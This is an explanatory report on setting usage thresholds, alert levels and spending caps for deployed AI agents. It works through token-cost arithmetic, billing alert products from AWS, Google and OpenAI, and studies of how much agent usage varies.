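# Usage thresholds and operator alerts for deployed AI agents

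## What usage thresholds and alert levels are

A usage threshold is the amount a computer service can consume before software alerts someone. The alert usually has a level that indicates how quickly the recipient should respond. Engineers have long run websites and payment systems this way. It is harder with AI agents because the number of steps an agent will take on a task isn't fixed in advance, and every step costs money.

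Here, an agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until a task ends. The operator is the person or team that runs the agent and is responsible for it. Operators watch usage to control spending and because an unusual bill is often an early sign that something has broken.

### The agent loop and its bill

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. One user message can lead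 to hundreds of tool calls.

Below, a "request" is one call to the model. A session is one run of an agent on one task and consists of many requests. A dashboard that counts users' messages could show one message when the provider bills for hundreds of requests.

Providers meter text in tokens, units of roughly four characters. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens (what the model reads) and $10 per million output tokens (what it writes). Multiplying each call's input and output tokens by their rates and adding up the calls gives the token cost of a session. Anthropic also charges one cent for each web search and $0.08 for each hour that an agent runs on its managed service.

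*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared agentic coding with simpler coding tasks and found that input tokens drive the cost of agents. Its agentic tasks used on average about 3,500 times the tokens of a single-round reasoning task. Much of this comes from the agent's loop of repeated requests. Codex doesn't rely on the provider to store earlier requests, so it resends the history each time and the model reads it again.

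The growth has a simple formula, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, derive in a study of attacks that run up an agent's bill. Let P be the starting prompt and T the text added per call, both in tokens. The first call sends P, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and so on. Over N calls the input comes to

N·P + (N(N − 1)/2)·T

With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, 10 calls use 65,000 input tokens and 100 calls use 5,150,000, or 79 times as many. Such a session is working normally; Zhang and colleagues call the repeated billing an ordinary cost of continuity. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for conversations, and *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes it in working coding agents, including Codex.

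Two techniques limit the growth. Compaction replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set size. If a program limits every prompt to 20,000 tokens, 100 calls can use no more than 2 million, and the total grows in proportion to the number of calls. Caching keeps the full history, but the provider stores the part of the prompt it has already processed and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. For Sonnet 5.5, reading a cached token costs 5% of the normal input price, after a 25% surcharge to store it for five minutes.

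### The support agent

The later calculations use one invented example so that they are easier to compare. A company runs a support agent that handles 1,000 sessions a day, with 10 calls a session at $0.02 a call. That makes 10,000 calls and $200 a day, or about 7 calls a minute under the simplifying assumption that customers arrive evenly around the clock. The budget for a 30-day month is $7,500. Normal use costs $6,000, which leaves $1,500.

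The price per call is realistic. In the 10-call session above, the average call reads 6,500 tokens, which costs $0.013 at Sonnet 5.5's uncached rate. If it also writes 700 tokens, that adds $0.007.

The agent's fault is a retry loop, in which a tool fails and the program resends the same request once a second indefinitely. Each call costs $0.05 because it resends the session's long history (about 21,500 tokens, at the same prices). The loop adds 3,600 calls and $180 an hour to an agent that normally spends a little over $8 an hour. It would use up the month's spare $1,500 in eight hours and twenty minutes.

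### Three measures

The request rate is the number of calls in a rolling window, such as the most recent minute, five minutes or hour. It reacts quickly, so when the retry loop raises the support agent's rate from 7 calls a minute to 67, a one-minute window shows the full increase one minute after the fault begins.

Cumulative cost is the total spent since the start of a budget period. It is the measure closest to what a finance department wants to know, but it is slow to show a sudden rise in spending. Suppose the loop starts at the end of the tenth day, when the agent has spent $2,000. An hour later the total is $2,188, still below the $2,500 that even spending would have reached by then. A person looking only at that total would think the agent was comfortably under budget.

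The remaining measure is a sudden departure from normal, which software detects by comparing current use with a baseline, a record of past normal use. Hourly spend of $188 against a usual $8 is about 23 times normal, regardless of how much of the monthly budget is left. The software can compare calls, cost or narrower quantities. *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suggests tokens per session, frequency of tool use, growth of the agent's memory and cost per completed task. Someone has to collect the baseline first and judge how much variation counts as ordinary.

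The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly distinguishes alerts triggered by a set limit, such as too many repeated tool calls within a given time, from statistical detection of unusual behaviour. It lists both as options for the same monitoring system.

### Why counting requests is not enough

Request counts are easy to collect, but they can be a poor proxy for spend. GitHub, the code-hosting company, charged for its Copilot coding assistant by "premium requests". GitHub (2026) announced that it would bill by tokens from June 1, because a quick question and a coding session lasting hours could cost the user the same amount. GitHub had been absorbing much of the difference in cost, and it called the old model unsustainable.

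The support agent shows how far apart the two numbers can drift. All the costs below assume Sonnet 5.5's prices and no caching.

| What happens that day | Calls | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal use | 10,000 | $200 |
| The operator adds browser tools, which the agent never uses | 10,000 | $332 |
| Twenty sessions run to 100 calls each | 11,800 | $416 |
| The retry loop runs for one hour | 13,600 | $380 |

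The browser row uses Anthropic's published estimate that declaring its browser tools adds about 6,600 input tokens to a request. The program sends the declaration with every call, so input per session roughly doubles while the request rate doesn't change. At $332 a day, the monthly budget runs out on the 23rd day.

The row with twenty long sessions is the harder case for anyone setting a limit on calls. The day's cost more than doubles because 2% of sessions run long, but calls rise only 18%, as they might on a busy day. If the rise had come from 18% more customers, the day would have cost $236.

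Caching narrows the gap, but a session's cost then depends on how much of the stored history its calls reuse. A 100-call session costs about $1.46 if every call reuses the history and $11.00 if none does, for the same calls and the same tokens. Reuse is easy to lose because the new prompt has to begin with exactly the stored text. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order and so missed the cache. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, the applications that frequently rearrange their prompts reuse 1% or less. An operator would notice a cache failure by tracking dollars, but not by tracking calls or total tokens.

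Model choice also affects cost, as GitHub's documentation for Copilot users points out. Moving the support agent from Sonnet 5.5 to Opus 5.5 would double its token prices without changing any of the counts. *TokenCast* (2026), a method for forecasting token use, ties the remaining cost of a session in progress to the number of calls to come and the length of their inputs.

The request rate is still useful because the program that makes the calls can count them itself, without waiting for billing data. Counting requests can also reveal a loop of very cheap calls, which may barely raise the bill while it uses up the provider's request limit and blocks other work. The count supplements a cost measure but cannot replace it.

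### Three alert levels

The clearest definitions of alert levels are based on the response each level requires. Google's *Introduction* to its book on site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, lists only three valid kinds of monitoring output. An alert means that a person must act immediately. A ticket means that a person must act but can wait a few days without causing damage. A log entry is kept for later diagnosis, and nobody reads it unless something else prompts them to.

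Critical, warning and informational alerts follow almost the same pattern. A critical alert requires immediate action. Someone should look at a warning within hours, whereas Google's ticket can wait for days. An informational alert goes into a record for later reading. The shorter deadline for warnings suits agents because their costs can climb quickly. The support agent's retry loop, for example, would spend more than the whole monthly budget in two days.

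For the support agent, a day with 18% more customers is informational, while the retry loop is critical. The browser tools merit a warning because the extra $132 a day will exceed the budget in about three weeks, but the problem can wait until working hours.

AWS instead separates warning from critical by how far a measure has moved from its baseline. This is easier to automate, and the two definitions will often agree, but they can disagree for small agents and slow faults. An agent whose cost suddenly rises from $1 to $10 a day is very far from its baseline, yet the problem can wait until Monday. Statistical distance is better treated as evidence about which response is needed. The operator still has to choose the response, and IMDA asks for that choice to be made for each alert. Lower-priority alerts go to a scheduled review, while higher-priority ones may pause the agent until a person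 has reviewed them. For a catastrophic malfunction, IMDA mentions terminating the agent and switching to a fallback.

Software should set an alert's level before sending it. Google objects to the common practice of emailing staff whenever a value crosses a threshold, because someone then has to work out whether each email requires action.

### Alerts and hard caps

An alert only notifies people, so the retry loop keeps spending $3 a minute until somebody reads the message and stops it. A hard cap stops or refuses further use automatically. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends enforcing budget limits through checks that run before each call, "not alerts after the fact", with separate limits for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. It also recommends running the checks outside that loop, so that a manipulated prompt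 cannot make the agent bypass them.

Suppose the support agent has a cap of $1 per session. The cap ends the retry loop within 20 seconds, after at most twenty calls. It also cuts off any uncached session that needs more than 27 calls, including one in which the agent is helping a difficult customer. If one faulty session trips a monthly cap on the whole agent, every customer loses the service.

Operators can also slow an agent down, which is a middle option between sending an alert and stopping it. For sustained heavy use, AWS recommends throttling, which slows calls as a daily budget runs low. It recommends cutoffs only for individual runaway sessions. GitHub lets business customers either pay for usage beyond their included credits or cap spending at that point. Most operators will want both alerts and caps, with the alert set low enough that a person has time to act before usage reaches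 the cap.

### What usage data cannot show

Anthropic charges for a call that uses the operator's own tools by the number of input and output tokens, as it does for any other call, so the price doesn't reflect the consequences of the action. If the support agent refunds the wrong customer or deletes an account, the call costs about $0.02, the same as looking up a delivery date. One such call among 10,000 doesn't noticeably change any of the three measures.

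IMDA suggests that a person approve irreversible actions, such as payments, outgoing messages and permanent deletion of data, before the agent takes them. It also advises giving priority to monitoring high-risk activities, such as database updates and financial transactions. Monitoring these activities requires a record of which tool the agent called and with what instructions, which a bill does not contain.

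A retry loop, a successful sale and a deliberate attack can all cause the same steep rise in hourly spend, so an operator has to open the sessions to find out which one caused it.

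## What published guidance recommends and what alerting products offer

AWS's guidance on agent costs advises operators to collect two to four weeks of usage data before setting alert thresholds, because a detector with too little history raises false alarms and staff stop trusting it. As a starting point, the guidance recommends a warning when a measure moves two standard deviations (the typical distance of values from their average) from its baseline, and a critical alert when it moves three. If the support agent's cost averages $200 a day with a standard deviation of $20, the warning comes at $240 and the critical alert at $260, and a healthy agent will sometimes cross both.

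For faults particular to agents, AWS suggests multiples of normal use:

| Pattern | Starting limit |
|---|---|
| Tokens used by a session | 5 times the session average |
| Tool calls | 3 times the baseline rate |
| Growth of the agent's stored memory | 2 times per hour |
| Cost of a workflow involving several agents | 2 times the historical average |

AWS calls these reasonable initial thresholds but cites no tests of them or of the two- and three-standard-deviation rule.

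The two sets of numbers can also give different limits. A limit of k times the average matches three standard deviations only if the standard deviation is (k − 1)/3 of the average, which is 33% for the 2× limit and 133% for the 5× limit. The support agent's daily cost has a standard deviation of 10% of the average, so its critical alert, set at three standard deviations, fires at 1.3 times the average, well below the 2× limit. For tokens per session, AWS recommends both kinds of limit without saying which takes precedence.

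A session can reach a limit of five times the average token use in only two and a half times the usual number of calls, because the history grows with each call. A normal 10-call session of the support agent uses about 72,000 tokens, so the limit is 360,000, and a session passes that on its 25th call. A customer with a complicated problem could need that many calls. The retry loop would pass the limit within 17 seconds, but the detector would flag it at that point only if tokens are added up after each call rather than at the end of the session.

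The limit on tool calls depends on a time window that AWS doesn't specify. Suppose the support agent makes about as many tool calls as model calls, and the loop repeats the failed tool call every second. With a one-minute window, the limit is 21 tool calls, and the loop exceeds it in about 15 seconds. With a rolling 24-hour window, the limit is 30,000, and the loop runs for five and a half hours and costs $1,000 before reaching it.

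The support agent spends between $2,800 and $5,600 with no anomaly detection while the operator collects a baseline, so fixed limits have to cover those weeks. AWS's companion guidance on cutoffs recommends counting each session's steps and cumulative cost, with a separate cap on tool calls, but it gives no amounts. It also recommends a cost review before developers add an expensive tool or switch to a pricier model. Such a review could have caught the support agent's browser tools before they added $132 a day.

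AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends recalculating the baseline over weekly rolling windows for an agent that developers are still changing, and monthly or less often for a stable one. AWS reasons that legitimate use changes as an agent matures, so a baseline fixed at launch will eventually flag every day as abnormal. It still expects static thresholds to catch obvious breakages and recommends anomaly detection for gradual changes. This advice is sensible, though AWS again cites no tests.

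### What the billing products measure

Operators can get cost alerts from the company that bills them for the model. AWS Budgets compares spending with an amount the operator sets. AWS Cost Anomaly Detection compares it with a machine-learning model's prediction based on past use. Google Cloud offers both approaches and describes them in *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* and *View and manage cost anomalies*. It added hard caps in July 2026 and covers their settings in *Manage spend cap budgets*. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both alerts and hard limits.

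| Product and date | What triggers an alert | Data lag | History needed | Who receives it | Can it stop use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets (undated documentation) | Actual or forecast cost or usage passes a set amount | Updates up to three times a day, usually 8–12 hours apart | None for actual spending, about five weeks for forecasts | Up to 10 email addresses and one notification channel | Yes, through an attached action |
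| AWS Cost Anomaly Detection (July 2026) | Spending exceeds the expected amount by a set sum, percentage or both | Up to 24 hours | 10 days | Up to 10 email addresses or one notification channel | Alerts only |
| Google Cloud budgets (undated documentation) | Actual or forecast cost passes a percentage of the budget | Usually within a day, sometimes longer | None for actual spending | Billing administrators and users by default, or others the operator picks | Alerts only |
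| Google early anomalies (preview, 24 July 2026) | A service's daily AI cost departs from its baseline | 20–40 minutes | No stated minimum | Billing administrators by default | Alerts only |
| Google spend caps (preview, 27 July 2026) | Estimated cost passes 50%, 80% or 100% of the cap | Minutes for AI services | None | Billing administrators and project owners | Yes, at 100% |
| OpenAI alerts and hard limits (limits restored 22 July 2026) | Monthly spending reaches a dollar amount | Enforcement is "not instantaneous" | None | Email addresses the operator picks | Hard limits can, alerts can't |

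Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing release notes* give the launch dates for Google's previews. Microsoft Azure also sends anomaly emails. In July 2025, these listed the day's largest cost changes compared with the previous 60 days, according to Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost*. Azure sends the email only once, when it detects the anomaly, while AWS Cost Anomaly Detection keeps sending notifications for as long as an anomaly stays above the threshold.

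Operators who want informational, warning and critical alerts will mostly have to define those levels themselves. AWS allows up to five alerts on each budget and lets the operator decide what each one means. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend* likewise advises customers to define a response for each threshold. AWS Cost Anomaly Detection labels anomalies by severity, but the label measures how unusual the spending is. AWS explains that a small rise in a very steady bill counts as high severity, while a big rise in an irregular bill counts as low. An operator who wakes someone for every high-severity anomaly would therefore sometimes do so over small sums.

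### Alerts at a percentage of the budget

Budget alerts often come at round percentages of the monthly total. AWS's documentation gives an example of a budget alert at 80%, and Google sends emails about its spend caps at fixed points of 50%, 80% and 100%. Neither company cites a test showing that these percentages work better than others. The companies may have chosen them mainly because they are easy to explain to a finance department.

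Google's percentages would trigger alerts at $3,750, $6,000 and $7,500 on the support agent's $7,500 budget. Normal spending passes the first threshold on the 19th day of every month and reaches the second at the end of the 30th. If the retry loop starts at the end of the tenth day, total spending reaches $3,750 just over nine and a quarter hours later. By then the loop alone has cost about $1,670, which is more than the $1,500 the budget leaves above normal monthly spending. The first alert would therefore come too late to keep the month within budget, even if the billing data had no lag.

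The severity of an alert depends on the date as well as the percentage, so fixed labels such as informational at 50%, warning at 80% and critical at 100% are not enough. The support agent reaches 80% on the last day of a normal month. If it reached 50% on the fifth day, it would be spending at nearly four times its usual rate, and someone should immediately find out why.

Forecast alerts help because they compare the month's projected total with the budget. After the browser tools raise the support agent's cost to $332 a day, a forecast that reflected the new rate would exceed the $7,500 budget well before actual spending did. But AWS needs about five weeks of usage data to produce a forecast, so a new agent goes through its first month without one. AWS also sends an alert on actual spending only once per budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold.

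### How late and how sensitive the anomaly alerts are

AWS Cost Anomaly Detection runs about three times a day on billing data that can lag by 24 hours. At $180 an hour, the retry loop could cost $4,320 before AWS detects it. The daily summary email can delay the alert by most of another day because AWS compiles it at midnight UTC. To get each alert as soon as AWS detects an anomaly, an operator has to set up a notification channel.

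Google expects its early anomaly alerts to arrive 20 to 40 minutes after the usage, during which the loop would cost $60 to $120. That large improvement makes the alert useful for stopping a fault as well as explaining a bill. However, the feature is in preview, and it sends an alert only after the loop pushes the day's cost past a threshold that Google sets and customers can't change. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) describes the system as a seasonal baseline of daily costs for each service, but gives no rate of false alarms or missed faults.

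AWS customers can get faster alerts by monitoring tokens directly. Barking Iguana's *Flash Card*, a study note for developers, recommends three layers of monitoring to catch a runaway bill on Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from several developers. A token alarm in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, responds within minutes, Cost Anomaly Detection can take up to a day, and a budget covers the month. AWS's agent guidance also describes Cost Anomaly Detection as a billing-level backstop.

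Since March 2023, AWS's cost-reporting tool has alerted new customers by default when spending is both 40% and $100 above the expected amount. AWS says it chose these figures to produce useful alerts without overwhelming customers, but it publishes no test of them. These thresholds work reasonably well for the support agent, provided AWS tracks its spending separately. If expected spending is $200 a day, a day must cost more than $300 to trigger an alert. A day with 18% more customers costs $236 and doesn't trigger one. Days with the browser tools ($332), an hour of the retry loop ($380) or the twenty long sessions ($416) all do.

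The default would miss a rise to $260 a day, which is only 30% above normal but exceeds the budget over a full month, at $7,800. A budget alert can catch this case, which is a good reason to run both products.

Tracking each agent's costs separately matters more than the exact percentage. If the company spends $5,000 a day on the same service across many agents, the loop's first $180 adds less than 4%. AWS notes that a monitor on a whole account can miss a rise in one service if another falls by the same amount, and a drop in one agent's spending can hide another's fault in the same way. AWS recommends labelling each agent's costs with its own tag so the detector can track them separately.

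Comparing costs over equivalent periods also helps. Until November 2025, AWS compared the current day's incomplete costs with full days from the past, which delayed detection. AWS (2025) then switched to comparing rolling 24-hour periods and similar times of day. It expects the change to reduce false alarms for workloads that are busy in the morning and quiet at night, which would include an agent that serves office workers.

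New agents have the least protection because the detectors need history. AWS's product starts after 10 days, less than the two weeks of baseline data that AWS's agent guidance calls for. In September 2025, Google's detector required at least six months of past spending, according to Google Cloud's *Manage anomalies*. Google's August 2026 documentation states no minimum, so operators can't tell from it when the detector becomes reliable for a new agent.

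### The gap for Claude on Bedrock

For part of 2026, AWS Cost Anomaly Detection didn't cover Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock, which were among the most widely used models on AWS's platform. They were excluded because their costs were billed through AWS Marketplace, AWS's store for other companies' products, under the name "Anthropic, PBC". AWS had published the exclusion by June, and in July the product's documentation said that it "does not monitor third-party products and services available through AWS Marketplace", giving Claude on Bedrock as an example.

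The support agent runs on Claude, so on Bedrock its retry loop would have raised no anomaly alert, however much it spent. An operator whose monitor worked for the rest of the AWS bill could easily have taken the lack of alerts to mean that the agent's spending was normal. AWS advised customers to use AWS Budgets for these charges and explained how to filter a budget for Marketplace costs. Such a budget alerted them at a fixed amount but did not compare spending with normal use, so the warnings came late, as described above.

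On 19 August 2026, AWS (2026) announced that Cost Anomaly Detection now monitors third-party models on Bedrock, including Claude. Customers who use AWS's managed monitor for services don't have to set anything up. The change applies in all of AWS's commercial regions except its US government and China regions. Barking Iguana describes these models as an exception and notes that other Marketplace charges still need a budget. The earlier exclusion also covered models that customers deploy through Bedrock Marketplace. AWS's announcement doesn't mention those models, so anyone who uses them should check whether they are covered before relying on the detector.

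### Products that can stop an agent

A Google spend cap covers one service in one project and pauses new requests once estimated spending for the month exceeds the cap. Requests already in progress run to completion, and Google bills for any excess that accrues before the cap takes effect, so it suggests setting the cap slightly below the real limit. Nambi says that caps on AI services trigger within minutes. At $3 a minute, the retry loop would spend another $30 during a ten-minute delay.

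The estimate uses list prices, before any discounts. A customer with a 20% discount and a $7,500 cap would lose service when the actual bill reached $6,000, which is what the support agent spends in a normal month. The cap also covers every agent that uses the same service in that project, so one faulty agent can stop the others. Giving each important agent its own project avoids this.

After an operator lifts a spending cap, it won't trigger again that month unless the operator also raises the amount. Someone who restores service before fixing a retry loop could therefore leave the loop running without a cap for the rest of the month. In a July announcement from Google, Nambi wrote that the block stays until someone lifts it, but according to Google's current documentation, it also lifts automatically at the start of the next month. A fault that hasn't been fixed by then would start incurring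 charges again.

OpenAI's hard limits apply to a whole organisation or one project. Once tracked spending reaches the limit, requests fail with an error, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains that retrying won't restore access. Many programs automatically retry failed requests, so developers should make the agent stop when it receives this error.

OpenAI has changed how its project spending limits work. In May 2024, *OpenAI* (Willison, 2024) quoted a console notice saying that the company would reject requests once a project exceeded its monthly cap. In a later thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reported setting a $1 budget on a test project, passing it, and receiving a warning email while requests continued to work. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that project limits were no longer hard limits. *Google shipped hard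 monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026) dates the return of hard limits to 22 July 2026. Other operators could run the same $1 test before trusting a cap, and again whenever the provider changes its billing controls.

Setting up a hard stop takes more work on AWS. AWS's *Configuring a budget action* describes how an operator can attach an action to a budget alert, such as applying a policy that prevents an account from creating more resources. For Claude on Bedrock, AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* combines several budget alerts with a small program that stops usage at the cap. If that program waits for AWS Budgets to update, it will be hours late. AWS also warns that its automatic scaling service can restart a server that a budget action has shut down, unless a second action removes the necessary permissions.

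A monthly cap is a poor defence against a single runaway session. With only a $7,500 monthly cap, the retry loop that starts at the end of day ten runs for another 29 hours, and customers then have no support agent for almost 19 days. The $1 session cap would stop it within seconds. Baker, who writes for the software vendor Torii, says that Anthropic and AWS have built controls for individual runs, while OpenAI and Google limit spending per billing period. He dates Anthropic's Enterprise Spend Limits API to 2 July 2026 and AWS's cost controls for its agent platform to 6 August, and also mentions a session budget from Anthropic.

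Baker also notes that each company can limit only the spending it bills for. If the support agent switches to a second provider whenever the first refuses a request, a loop that reaches the first provider's cap will continue with the second. The operator then needs its own software to limit the total cost of a session across both providers.

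## How much the usage of working agents varies

AWS's suggested limits of two to five times normal use help only if healthy agents rarely exceed them. Repeated runs of one task usually cost within a factor of two of each other, but a deployed agent's sessions can differ by a factor of several hundred.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Most controlled studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check the agent's fix. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* ran eight models on all 500, four times each. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the most extreme case, one run used 30 times the tokens of another. The most expensive problems also varied the most from run to run.

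*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) used only five of these problems and one model, Kimi K3, but ran every combination of task, wording and thinking effort (how much the model reasons) 15 times, for a total of 2,700 runs. The costs of repeated runs had a median geometric standard deviation of 1.34. If the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, about two thirds of runs cost between the typical amount divided by 1.34 and the typical amount multiplied by 1.34, which is $0.15 to $0.27 for a support agent session that typically costs $0.20.

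With a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, the most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the factor of two in the larger study. Smékal also found that the spread in dollars grows almost in proportion to the average cost. A limit set as a multiple of normal cost therefore suits repeated tasks better than a fixed dollar margin.

Smékal's experiment also shows that a limit can easily stop runs that would have succeeded. The first version limited each run to 60 turns of the agent's loop, which cut off 112 runs. When Smékal repeated them with a limit of 120 turns, 108 finished successfully. The lower limit had mostly stopped runs with brief task descriptions, because those took more turns.

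Long runs are not necessarily productive, though. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run of a problem to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files, so an unusually expensive session can be worth reading even if nothing has broken.

### Differences between tasks and set-ups

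Usage varies more between tasks than between repeated runs of the same task. Smékal's five tasks had median costs from $0.11 to $1.16. In the larger study of 500 problems, the problem that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest.

Experts' estimates of how long a problem would take a human developer poorly predict how many tokens an agent will use on it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.32, where 1 would mean they ranked the problems in the same order. Of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem in the over-an-hour group. An operator who sets a low limit for "easy" tasks will stop some of them unnecessarily.

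Changing an agent's set-up also changes its normal usage. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems. In Smékal's runs, raising the thinking effort from low to maximum multiplied the cost by 3.6 to 6.5, depending on the task. Reducing a full task description to a short user story raised costs by 30% on average, but by 115% on one task. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a 2.5-fold difference in cost per completed feature between harnesses (the programs that run the agent's loop) running the same model. Any of the larger changes could push a healthy agent past a limit of twice its old average on the first day.

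Token counts can also be a poor guide to cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* describes a test in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* measured one application in which over 99% of the estimated cost came from renting the computers on which the agent ran scientific simulations, so a token alert would miss almost all of the spending.

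### Predicting the cost of a session

If operators could predict a session's cost, they could give each session its own limit. The models' own predictions are not much help. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, these predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model tended to underestimate it.

*TokenCast* trained a separate forecasting program on runs drawn from a collection of 11,712 recorded runs by six models. Before a run started, the program's average error was 2.2% larger than that of the best rival method. During the run, when it could use data from finished calls, its error was 27.8% smaller. The program also gave each forecast a range meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. The ranges it gave before a run contained 82% of outcomes, compared with 52.7% for the models' own estimates.

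Some work is much easier to forecast. When GPT-5.4 answered questions about long documents, TokenCast's forecasts before the work began were off by 4.2% of average use, probably because the length of the document determines most of the use. An operator whose agent mainly does this kind of work could set fairly tight limits in advance.

An operator can also run the task once and see what it costs. When Smékal predicted the cost of a new task from the other four, the median error was 161%. A single trial run costing 11 cents reduced it to 36%, and ten trial runs reduced it only to 25%. Even after one trial, the operator would have to multiply the prediction by 1.9 to cover the average cost in 90% of the set-ups tested. A trial run could work well for a report that an agent writes every night, but not for the support agent, because it can't handle a customer's complaint once as a test.

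### Usage in deployment

Usage varies more outside experiments, as three sets of records show. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers' everyday work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) covers Microsoft 365 products, including Deep Research, which answers questions through long series of searches, and Enterprise Chat, which makes fewer calls per question. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses two weeks of use on a large platform for general-purpose agents. A session in these records can include several tasks, so it may be longer than a session of the support agent.

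| Measure | Sample | Median | High percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost per coding session (Zhu and colleagues) | 4,265 sessions | $0.61 | $13.40 (90th) | $178 |
| Tool calls per coding session (Zhu and colleagues) | 4,265 sessions | 25 | 176 (90th) | 1,438 |
| Model calls per Deep Research session (Arya and colleagues) | 691,293 sessions | 13 | – | 160 |
| Model calls per Enterprise Chat session (Arya and colleagues) | 13.2 million sessions | 3 | – | 52 |
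| Model calls per session on a general platform (Zheng and colleagues) | 948,400 sessions | 2 | 76 (95th) | 250 |

The average coding session cost $9.70, about 16 times the median. These figures imply that the most expensive 1% of sessions, about 43 of them, accounted for at least 18% of the total cost, and the cheaper half for no more than about 3%. Zheng and colleagues found a similar concentration in calls, with 5% of sessions making 56.1% of them.

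Cost varies less for smaller units of work. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the 99th percentile of cost is about 290 times the median for a session, 28 times for one user instruction and 10 times for a single model call. An operator can therefore set a tighter limit on each instruction than on a session that may stay open for days.

Other agents also send far more text per call than the support agent's average of 6,500 tokens. The median call on the general platform had about 70,000 input tokens, and the 90th percentile was 229,000. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) gives a similar median of 50,000 to 100,000, with only 200 to 500 tokens of output. Requests through OpenRouter, which passes them to many model providers, were much shorter, probably because its figures cover ordinary chat as well as agents. Their average length rose from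 under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 by late 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, so a baseline from two years ago would now be badly out of date.

Usage also varies with the time of day. On the general platform, calls on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. Tasks that start automatically were spread more evenly around the clock than tasks that people start, so an agent's baseline depends partly on how its tasks start.

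Some apparent changes in usage come from changes in how sessions are recorded. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding-agent sessions on GitHub, contains a two-week spike in late 2025 in which 35,080 of 54,299 sessions were requests for code review. Such sessions are rare at other times, so GitHub probably counted these requests as agent sessions only briefly. An alert on the number of sessions would have fired even if nobody had changed how they used the agents.

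AI spending varies widely between companies. Mint reports an estimate by Ramp, a corporate card provider, that the 1% of its clients with the highest AI spending per employee pay an average of about $7,450 per employee a month, while the median client pays $11. These figures cover each company's total AI spending, so they don't show what one agent normally spends in a month. They do suggest that no single dollar threshold suits everyone. A $100 rise, which is part of AWS's default alert, equals about nine months of spending per employee at the median client and less than half a day's at the top 1%.

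According to IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, Ramp's later data show that companies' AI spending has slowed while their token use has kept growing, which Ramp's lead economist attributes mainly to falling prices. An alert that tracks only dollars could therefore miss a fault after a price cut.

### What a long tail does to averages

When most sessions are cheap and a few are very expensive, the costs have a long upper tail. The expensive sessions pull the mean above the median. They raise the standard deviation even more, because its formula squares each session's distance from the mean.

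Suppose the support agent handles 200 sessions: 40 cost $0.10, 120 cost $0.20 and 40 cost $0.30. Now suppose one of the $0.20 customers instead has a complicated but legitimate problem that takes 100 calls and costs $11.00 without caching. The last column shows the same 200 sessions with three such customers.

| | No long sessions | One long session | Three long sessions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | $0.20 | $0.25 | $0.36 |
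| Standard deviation | $0.06 | $0.76 | $1.31 |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | $0.39 | $2.55 | $4.30 |
| Median | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| 99th percentile | $0.30 | $0.30 | $11.00 |

One customer's long session raises the mean session cost by 27% and makes the standard deviation 12 times larger. If the operator uses AWS's rule of three standard deviations for critical alerts, the limit for later sessions rises from $0.39 to $2.55. A faulty session that costs $2 would have triggered an alert before the long session but wouldn't afterwards.

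The median stays at $0.20 because the middle of the list hasn't changed. It reliably describes a typical session, but it doesn't show how expensive a legitimate session can be.

The 99th percentile here is the 198th of the 200 session costs, sorted from lowest to highest. One or two long sessions leave it at $0.30, and a third raises it to $11.00. Rare long sessions therefore don't affect it until they make up more than 1% of the total, and then it can jump a long way. With fewer than 100 sessions, the 99th percentile under this method is the cost of the most expensive session, so a new or rarely used agent doesn't have enough data for the percentile to be useful.

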